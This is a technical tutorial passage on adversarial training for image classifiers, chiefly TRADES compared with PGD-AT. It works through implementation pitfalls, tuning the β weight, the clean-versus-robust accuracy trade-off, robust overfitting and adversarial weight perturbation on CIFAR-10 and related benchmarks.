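With 50,000 training images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches. The full run makes about 39,100 weight updates and 391,000 attack steps.

The attack starts very near the clean image, so K times α must exceed ε for it to reach the edge of the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, a colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge on the fifth step, leaving five steps for corrections. Cutting the attack to three steps to save time, while leaving α at 0.007, would limit the perturbations to about 0.021. PGD-AT is less sensitive to this when it starts from a random point in the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues expect a more thorough search for x′ to produce a better defence.

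### Choices that Algorithm 1 leaves open

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. In training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch and updates a running average of each. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), which compared the code of several published defences, found that TRADES uses evaluation mode while it generates the attack, whereas the PGD-AT code of Rice and colleagues uses training mode. In training mode, the attack on one image depends on the other images in its batch, and every attack step updates the running averages using half-finished adversarial images. An implementation that uses evaluation mode for the attack must return to training mode before the weight update, since the documented training loop sets training mode only once per epoch.

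The two also differ in weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. The TRADES code sets it to 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues set it to 0.0005. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* tested settings such as weight decay, batch size and batch-normalisation mode, and found that poor choices can greatly reduce a model's performance.

The learning-rate schedule also varies, so two results labelled "TRADES" can come from noticeably different training runs. The TRADES paper specifies a rate of 0.1 and 100 epochs, but according to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the released code stops one epoch after lowering the rate. That study's code trains its TRADES baseline for 110 epochs, lowering the rate to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 105. It also uses a higher weight decay of 0.0005.

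An implementer also has to decide whether to recompute the clean prediction at every attack step. A user's attack loop in the PyTorch forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* recomputes it, while Torchattacks, a library of attacks, computes it once and stores it. With fixed weights, evaluation mode and no random layers, both give the same x′, and storing the prediction saves nine passes through the network when K is 10. The weight update still needs a new clean prediction with gradients switched on, because the gradient of the penalty runs through both the clean and adversarial predictions.

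Some details are easy to get wrong without noticing:

- PyTorch's KL function takes the attacked log-probabilities first and the clean probabilities second. Despite the order, this computes KL(p‖q), as TRADES requires.
- By default, that function averages over classes as well as images. On CIFAR-10 this divides the penalty by ten, so β = 6 acts like 0.6. The penalty should be a sum over classes and an average over images.
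- The projection in Algorithm 1 enforces only the ε limit. Zhang and colleagues scale images to the range from 0 to 1, so x′ also needs clipping to that range.
- If the data pipeline divides the colour values by their standard deviation before the attack, ε and α need the same division.

The released code targets PyTorch 0.4.1, and the forum user reported that a similar loop worked in version 1.0 but failed in 1.3. Anyone porting the released code should check that x′ moves and that the penalty is above zero.

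### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network's clean prediction is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the attack changes it to q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which flips the predicted label. The clean loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\ln 0.7 = 0.357$$

and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 = 0.208$$

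where the last digit reflects rounding. The TRADES loss is 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.61 at β = 6. The clean loss makes up 63% of the total in the first case and 22% in the second. PGD-AT would ignore the clean prediction, and its loss on the same attacked image would be −ln 0.4 = 0.916.

The gradient of each loss with respect to the logits shows which logits that loss trains the network to raise (negative entries) and which to lower (positive entries).

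| Loss | Acts on | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | clean logits | −0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | clean logits | 0.246 | −0.225 | −0.021 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | attacked logits | −0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| PGD-AT | attacked logits | −0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

PGD-AT pushes the attacked prediction towards certainty, (1, 0, 0). The TRADES penalty pushes it only as far as the clean prediction, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and does not change the third logit because the attack did not change that probability. The penalty also pushes the clean prediction towards the attacked one, which in this example is towards the wrong answer.

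On the clean image, the two parts of the TRADES loss have opposite effects on the correct class's logit. At β = 1, their gradients for that logit add up to −0.05, so training still raises it slightly. The sum becomes positive above a β of about 1.2 and reaches 1.17 at β = 6, where training brings the network's two predictions closer together partly by making it less confident on the clean image. This is one way a large β lowers clean accuracy. The network can still learn the label, because the same weights produce both predictions. At β = 6, the gradients for the correct class on the clean and adversarial images add up to −0.63, so a weight change that affected both images equally would still raise the correct logit.

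In its experiments on β, the paper says it uses cross-entropy between p and q as the penalty. With that penalty, the attack would find the same x′, but the weight update would also reduce the entropy of the clean prediction. In the example, the penalty's gradient with respect to the correct clean logit would be −0.066 instead of 0.246, and the total gradient at β = 6 would be −0.69 instead of 1.17. A β tuned for one version of the penalty therefore may not suit the other.

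### An attack without labels

The label y appears only in the clean loss in step 6, so the attack can push some misclassified images towards their correct labels and can also make a correct prediction more confident. Suppose the attacker in the example could also reach an image that the network classifies as (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). This prediction is correct and more confident than the clean one, but its divergence from the clean prediction is 0.327, well above the 0.208 of the image that flips the label. The TRADES attack would therefore select this image, while the PGD-AT attack would not because the loss there is only 0.051.

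The two attacks are nearly the same when the network is nearly certain of the correct class, because p is then close to (1, 0, 0) and the divergence is close to −ln q₁, which PGD-AT maximises. On images that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, TRADES trains partly against changes that an attacker seeking a wrong label would never make.

The TRADES penalty does not use labels, so a mislabelled photograph distorts only the clean loss. By contrast, PGD-AT would choose its attack to move the prediction away from the false label, then train the network to output that label on the attacked photograph.

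### Splitting the KL gradient in two

The table above shows that the penalty does not treat its two predictions alike. The correct class receives 0.246 on the clean side and −0.300 on the attacked side. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, traced this asymmetry to two different losses inside the KL divergence. Write z for the clean logits and z′ for the attacked ones, and let

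$$d_{jk} = (z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)$$

be the amount by which the attack reduces the gap between classes j and k. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j\,p_k\,d_{jk}$$

The first is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, with the clean prediction in place of the label. The second compares the logits pair by pair. In the example, the gap between the first two logits is 1.25 on the clean image and −0.22 on the attacked one, so d₁₂ is 1.48. With a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, it contributes 0.207. Classes 1 and 3 contribute 0.039, for a total of 0.246.

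The following loss has the same gradients, with a bar marking quantities that training treats as constants:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k}\overline{p_j p_k}\,\big(z_j - z_k - \overline{(z'_j - z'_k)}\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_j \overline{p_j}\,\ln q_j$$

The first part is a weighted squared error that acts only on the clean logits, and the second is a cross-entropy that acts only on the attacked logits. The factor of ¼ cancels the 2 from differentiating the square and another 2 from counting each pair of classes twice. This loss has the same gradients as the KL divergence but a different value: in the example, the loss is 1.18 and the KL divergence is 0.208.

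With the parts separated, each can be changed without the other, and the 2024 paper makes two changes. The first lets the squared error act on the attacked logits as well. This matters most in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one whose weights are fixed. The larger network supplies p, so the squared error has no weights to train and has no effect. In TRADES, one network makes both predictions and both parts are already active, so there is less to fix.

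The paper also replaces the weights p_j p_k. If the network misclassifies a clean image, these weights are largest for pairs that include the wrong class. The new weights are computed from the average prediction over all training images in the image's true class, which is more stable. This version of the penalty needs labels to identify that class.

As a third change, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, raised the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1, which makes them more equal. With γ = 0.4, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights in the example falls from 7 to 2.2. They tested the changes on CIFAR-100, starting from a version of TRADES that includes AWP and a perturbation limit that grows during training.

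| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error acts on both predictions | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with smoothed weights from each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| The same, with smoothed weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows should be equal in theory, so the 0.33-point gap between their clean accuracies roughly shows how much results vary between runs. Letting the squared error act on both predictions adds only 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which is too little to conclude much from. The same change added 0.57 points in a distillation test on ImageNet, as one would expect if the defect mainly affects distillation. Smoothing the weights accounts for most of the robustness gain, while class averages mostly improve clean accuracy.

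It is less clear that the smoothness itself is responsible. Every weight is below 1, so raising it to a power below 1 also makes it larger. The best settings that Cui and colleagues found also give the squared error and the cross-entropy equal coefficients of 5, whereas in the KL divergence the squared error's coefficient is a quarter of the cross-entropy's. Both choices increase the emphasis on matching the logits, and the published ablations do not separate this effect from that of smoothing.

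The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10. With WRN-34-10, the generalised loss reaches 84.80% clean accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for the published AWP result. Cui and colleagues also took an existing recipe that trains on millions of generated images and replaced only its KL term, so only the loss differed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.28 points. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.37%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.07 points.

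## Choosing the weight between clean and robust accuracy

To see how β affects clean and robust accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β from 0.1 to 5 and attacked each network with PGD-20. The table gives results for seven of these values. The last column shows how many points of robust accuracy were gained for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with the row above.

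| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 ± 0.06% | 26.53 ± 1.17% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56 ± 0.22% | 37.71 ± 0.67% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 ± 0.28% | 44.68 ± 0.31% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 ± 0.05% | 48.22 ± 0.07% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 ± 0.41% | 49.67 ± 0.32% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 ± 0.22% | 50.25 ± 0.19% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 ± 0.03% | 50.64 ± 0.33% | 0.3 |

As β increases from 1 to 5, clean accuracy falls by 5.29 points and robust accuracy rises by 5.96 points. The early increases in β gain much more robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost than the late ones. On 10,000 test images, raising β from 4 to 5 adds 118 mistakes on clean images and prevents only 39 under attack.

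Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus boundary error, which explains why raising β has diminishing returns. Increasing β from 1 to 5 reduces boundary error by 11.25 points, from 42.33% to 31.08%, but the loss of clean accuracy cancels nearly half of that reduction. Once clean accuracy falls faster than boundary error, a larger β lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

A larger network gains more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. With WRN-34-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 6 therefore gained 2.0 robust points per clean point lost, compared with 1.1 for ResNet-18 when β rose from 1 to 5.

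On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.28% to 99.16%, and raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 94.75% to 95.65%. The loss is probably small because the task is easier. Even on MNIST, though, too large a β can lower both accuracies in a small network. When Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) raised β from 1 to 6 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, the smaller of their two MNIST networks lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points of robust accuracy, while the larger one improved slightly on both.

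### The same trade under AutoAttack

PGD-20 is a fairly weak test by current standards. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 using TRADES at three values of β, and tested them with AutoAttack as well. Each network was a WRN-28-4, a narrower wide residual network, trained for 200 epochs. The exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy here uses the AutoAttack figures.

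| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94 ± 1.84% | 50.23 ± 0.39% | 47.51 ± 0.33% | |
| 6 | 84.21 ± 0.67% | 52.33 ± 0.38% | 49.53 ± 0.05% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 82.40 ± 0.30% | 53.12 ± 0.23% | 49.88 ± 0.16% | 0.2 |

Raising β from 3 to 6 increases robust accuracy by about 2 points, well outside the spread between runs. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.73 points, but clean accuracy at β = 3 varied by 1.84 points, so the estimated gain of 2.8 robust points per clean point lost could easily be 1 or 5. The step from 6 to 9 is easier to judge. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.81 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.35 points, which is only about twice the spread.

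Raising β from 6 to 9 improves robust accuracy by 0.79 points under PGD-20, more than double the gain under AutoAttack. An even weaker attack can reverse the ranking of two networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested their two WRN-34-10 networks with C&W and L-BFGS, two older optimisation-based attacks. Under C&W, the network trained with β = 1 reached 84.03% accuracy, compared with 81.24% for the more robust network trained with β = 6. C&W caused so few errors that these figures mostly reflect clean accuracy.

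### Why a published value may not transfer

Zhang and colleagues recommend a β between 1 and 10 and say TRADES is not very sensitive to it. In their own table, however, clean accuracy varies by five points for β between 1 and 5, so β still needs to be tuned within the recommended range.

The best β depends on the training data and the loss. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images, with squared error in place of KL divergence. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.13% at β = 2, 61.11% at β = 4 and 60.78% at β = 6, while clean accuracy fell throughout, from 89.28% to 86.64%. The gain at β = 4 is barely larger than the variation between runs, but raising β from 4 to 6 clearly doesn't improve robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues saw a similar plateau on Restricted ImageNet,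 a subset of ImageNet's classes, with ε = 0.005. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 90.75% to 88.92% and left robust accuracy near 82%.

Two implementations can produce very different robust accuracy at the same nominal weight. Zhang and colleagues measured 37.71% with ResNet-18 at a weight of 0.2. Hou and Liu (2026) report 3.31% for the same weight, type of network and dataset in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained for twice as long with a tenth of the weight decay, which may explain part of the gap.

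Hou and Liu's results also show that you can set the trade-off by training with PGD-AT and changing ε. Here are their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each tested with PGD-20 at two attack sizes.

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | Attacks of 4/255 | Attacks of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

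Against attacks of 8/255, the number of robust points gained per clean point lost falls from 4.1 to 3.0 to 1.5 as the training limit ε doubles. The last doubling lowers clean accuracy by 4.44 points and raises robust accuracy against attacks of 4/255 by 0.20 points. For someone who expects only small perturbations, it is therefore better to reduce ε before adjusting β.

### A procedure for choosing β

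A sweep needs a limit on clean loss, because robust accuracy alone will usually favour a β with a poor exchange rate.

1. Train an ordinary network, note its clean accuracy, and decide how many points the application can afford to lose.
2. Set aside some training images, such as 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000, and keep them out of training.
3. Train with a few well-spaced values, such as 1, 3, 6 and 9, and leave every other setting alone. Repeat with another random seed if there is enough compute.
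4. Measure clean accuracy on the held-out images, then attack them with AutoAttack.
5. Discard every β that exceeds the permitted clean loss, and take the one with the highest robust accuracy from the rest. If two are closer than the spread between runs, take the smaller β.
6. Use the test set once, to report the result.

With 5,000 held-out images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing the networks on the same images reduces the error in the difference, but a gap as small as the one between β = 6 and β = 9 in the results of Ye and colleagues would still be hard to detect.

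The 2019 sweep can illustrate step 5, although its figures come from test images. Hou and Liu measured 95.09% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. If the application can lose ten points, clean accuracy must be at least 85.09%. The largest β that meets this limit is 2, which gives 48.22% robust accuracy. If the application can lose twelve points, β = 3 also qualifies and raises robust accuracy by another 1.45 points.

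### How the share of attacked inputs changes the choice

The acceptable clean loss depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share s of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,A_{\text{clean}} + s\,A_{\text{rob}} = A_{\text{clean}} - s\,R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where A stands for accuracy and R_bdy is the boundary error. A larger β is worth having only if s exceeds the clean accuracy lost divided by the reduction in boundary error. For the AutoAttack results above, β = 6 overtakes β = 3 when s passes 27%, and β = 9 overtakes β = 6 only at 84%.

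The table below adds an ordinary network, which we assume has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. These figures are close to what Hou and Liu measured on two other networks. Each entry is the expected accuracy.

| Share attacked | Ordinary training | β = 3 | β = 6 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
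| 50% | 47.5% | 66.2% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 53.1% |

Ordinary training is best when attackers alter less than about 17% of inputs. Yang and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly see ordinary street signs. If robustness lowers accuracy on those signs, they write, the designer may be tempted to give it up.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true where attacks matter. Suppose attackers alter 1% of inputs, and a mistake on an altered input is c times as harmful as a mistake on an unaltered one. Then β = 3 beats ordinary training once c exceeds 21, β = 6 beats β = 3 above 36, and β = 9 beats β = 6 only above about 510. For a spam filter, c may be below 36, but it is well above 36 for a system that an attacker could use to steal money or cause a crash.

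The 27% and the 36 are rough because they depend on the loss of clean accuracy between β = 3 and β = 6, which is poorly measured. If the true loss is 2 points, the 27% becomes 50%. The formula also assumes that attackers draw images at random. An attacker who can choose the image, or try again after a failure, needs about two attempts against a network with 50% robust accuracy, and using β = 6 or β = 9 would not change that number much.

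Hou and Liu try to avoid a fixed choice between clean and robust accuracy by giving the network the attack size as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 version reaches 93.85% accuracy on clean images and 45.16% under attacks of 8/255. Each figure requires a different setting of that input, so a defender can get both only by knowing which images an attacker has altered.

### A problem where the conflict is certain

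No network trained so far has avoided a conflict between clean and robust accuracy on photographs, although nobody has proved that the conflict is unavoidable. Researchers disagree about whether it comes from the data themselves, a shortage of training images, the definition of robust error, or the handling of images near the decision boundary.

The argument that the trade-off comes from the data rests on constructed problems, including Zhang and colleagues' alternating strips. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an earlier one that looks more like real classification in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time. Each of d other inputs is ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these other inputs is nearly useless alone, but their average has the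 same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every input by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak inputs from ηy to −ηy, making them look exactly like those of the other class. The same change hardly affects x₁, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that averages the weak inputs has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while one that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

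Tsipras and colleagues proved that this tradeoff applies to every classifier on this data. If x₁ is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 that is 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak inputs in some of the cases where x₁ is wrong. The attacker can make any case where x₁ is right look like one of those, and x₁ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong.

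More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the distribution itself. The theorem does not establish whether photographs resemble this distribution.

Yang and colleagues, who include Zhang, argue that real images do not force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212. The boxes of allowed changes around two images can overlap only if the images are within 2ε, or 0.062, of each other. They also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. This classifier picks the class of the possible image closest to the input. Neither constructed problem meets the condition, because the strips touch and the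 noise around the weak inputs has no limit.

This is good evidence that a change of 8/255 does not turn one class into another. It is much weaker evidence that a network can learn the classifier in the proof, which needs to know every possible image of each class. Two images are also far apart in ℓ∞ distance if even one of their 3,072 colour values differs a lot, so they can be well separated and still hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

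### Too few training images

Yang and colleagues also trained a network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at β = 6. It had both high clean accuracy (98.93%) and high robust accuracy (about 91% under PGD-10) on the training images, but only 84.46% and 48.58% on the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, raised the test figures to 84.69% and 52.32%. At β = 3, dropout raised clean test accuracy by 0.88 points and robust test accuracy by 2.38 points.

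Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how a finite training set can cause the trade-off even when a perfect robust classifier exists. They use a linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, where training picks the smallest weights that fit. Suppose two of the true weights are 1 and 0, and the original data contain no information about either. Ordinary training sets both to 0, which is wrong only for the first. Now add one correct example in which both inputs are 1, so the two weights must add up to 1. The smallest solution is 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the second weight wrong too.

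Adding the extra example makes the second weight wrong, although it was correct before. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first in new data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If the variances are equal, it falls from 1 to 0.5. An extra example can therefore make predictions worse even when the true model fits it perfectly. Adversarial training similarly adds correctly labelled examples that constrain a network in some directions and may distort it in others.

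Their remedy is robust self-training. They use an ordinarily trained network to label a large set of unlabelled images, then robustly train a new network on those images and the original ones. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this method's clean error is never higher than that of ordinary training, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

They also tested it with TRADES, using WRN-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy here is under a 20-step attack.

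| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raise both clean and robust accuracy by much more than any change of β could. For a fair comparison of clean accuracy, the ordinary network must also use these images. The gap between the ordinary and robust networks then shrinks from 11.2 points to 6.7, or by about 40%. The labels on those images also matter. A variant that only penalised changes in the prediction on the unlabelled images reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy, hardly different from plain TRADES.

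Experiments on training-set size are harder to reconcile. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between PGD-AT and ordinary training shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows, and they infer that it might vanish with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are very few training images but lowers it when there are more. Both could be true if the gap first grows and then shrinks as training data increases. Min and colleagues derived that pattern for weak attackers, but tested it only in simulations.

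### The definition of robust error

Pang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to the loss. PGD-AT compares the prediction at every permitted x′ with the label probabilities at the original image x. Suppose an ambiguous photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 70% chance. A model that predicts these probabilities still has a positive robust loss, because the target for both images is 90%. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise the loss, and training pushes the network towards predictions that are too smooth.

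Pang and colleagues proposed an alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the prediction at the attacked image x′ with the true probabilities at x′. A model that predicts the true probabilities therefore minimises both the clean and the robust loss. Training can't use SCORE directly because nobody knows the true probabilities at x′. But if a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant, which depends only on how quickly the true probabilities change with the image. These distances worked poorly in training, so Pang and colleagues used squared error instead.

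In TRADES with ResNet-18 and β = 6, replacing KL divergence with squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% over five runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.14% to 49.44%, which is within the spread across runs. Gaining two points of clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy is useful, but it does not show that the definition was the problem, because the squared-error runs also used half the learning rate and a β of 6 does not have the same strength with a different loss.

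The redefinition also leaves the usual test unchanged. Pang and colleagues accept that the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted range, and in that case SCORE and the standard definition count the same mistakes. They concede that a trade-off remains with finite data, and one appears in their own β sweep.

### Images near the decision boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues examined which training images cause the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They defined boundary samples as images that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, can make it misclassify. Some earlier methods give these images more weight, while others attack them less.

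Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and reduced the perturbation only on the boundary samples, to either 0.8/255 or zero. Robust accuracy barely changed, and the small perturbation improved clean accuracy. When they did the same to the other correctly classified images, the network lost much of its robustness. Attacking boundary samples at full strength thus seems to lower clean accuracy while adding very little robustness. The experiment used PGD-AT, so it is only indirect evidence about TRADES, whose penalty does not depend on the label.

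The RAAT method builds on this result. It attacks boundary samples less and adds a consistency penalty when the prediction for a blend of two attacked versions of an image differs from the same blend of the two clean predictions. The results below are averages of three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT, clean / robust | TRADES, clean / robust | RAAT, clean / robust |
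|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.75% / 16.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 51.14% / 20.02% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

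On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT has 4 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and about the same robust accuracy. Most of that lead comes from PGD-AT, the method RAAT extends, which was already 3.25 points ahead of TRADES. RAAT adds 0.77 points of clean accuracy and 1.20 points of robust accuracy to PGD-AT. On Tiny ImageNet with the larger network, RAAT has 1.82 points less clean accuracy than TRADES and 1.28 points more robust accuracy, a gain of 0.7 robust points per clean point lost. Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with only one TRADES setting in each case, so a different β might have narrowed these gaps.

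## Adding adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalisation gap, whereas ordinary training on clean images leaves a gap of less than 10 points in clean accuracy. AWP aims to narrow the robust gap by training the network to have a low loss even when its weights shift slightly.

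### Robust overfitting

Much of the gap appears late in training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on the test set peaks shortly after the learning rate is first cut and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. It is unusual in deep learning, where longer training rarely reduces accuracy on new data. The table gives their results for PGD-AT, converted from error rates. The final figure is an average over the last five epochs.

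| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The size of the fall on ImageNet is uncertain because the final figure has a spread of about 9 points. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changing the size of the network prevented the fall on CIFAR-10, although larger networks were more robust overall.

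The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose that epoch and reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a PreAct ResNet-18. Choosing the epoch on the test set, which leaks information, gave 53.3%.

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of a long schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. With early stopping, PGD-AT reached 57.7% under the PGD-20 attack that Zhang and colleagues used, slightly above the 56.6% they reported for TRADES. So at least part of TRADES's published advantage over PGD-AT came from stopping training at a better time.

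The loss worsens more than the accuracy. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports that the loss on attacked test images climbed to about 4, although assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Most of the excess came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

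### Plotting the weight loss landscape

The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the network's weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Flatness might help on new images because the test loss has a slightly different landscape, with its minimum at slightly different weights. If the minimum is flat, this small difference in weights barely raises the test loss.

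Nobody can plot a function of 11 million weights, so the AWP paper plots the loss along a line through the trained weights w:

$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w+\alpha d)$$

Here ρ is the PGD-AT objective, the average loss on attacked training images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction d from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Rescale each filter in d to have the same norm as the matching filter in w.
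3. For each value of α, shift the weights to w + αd and run a fresh PGD attack on that shifted network.
4. Plot the average loss on the attacked images against α.

The second step is needed because a network with ReLU activations can make the same predictions with weights of very different sizes. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. A shift of fixed size would affect the two versions differently, so the same classifier's loss could look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled.

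Two earlier groups skipped the third step. They attacked the original network once and reused those images at every α, which underestimates the loss because the images were crafted against different weights. Neither group found the expected link between flatness and generalisation. With fresh attacks, ten random directions gave curves of very similar shape. One curve takes about two hours to compute on a single graphics card, while a two-dimensional surface takes about four days.

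The network with the 41-point gap was most robust on test images at epoch 103. Its landscape was flat and its gap small until then, and afterwards the landscape sharpened as the gap widened. The same happened with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with an ℓ2 limit. It also happened under other learning-rate schedules, but the gap opened at different times, after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and about epoch 175 with a cyclic one. This makes it unlikely that sharpness and the gap both simply grow with the number of epochs.

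TRADES, MART, robust self-training and early-stopped PGD-AT all had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than PGD-AT run to the end. Early stopping had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Training stopped near epoch 100, when robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60%. A network can have a small gap because it has learned little, so a flat landscape is useful only if the network has also learned to resist attacks on its training images.

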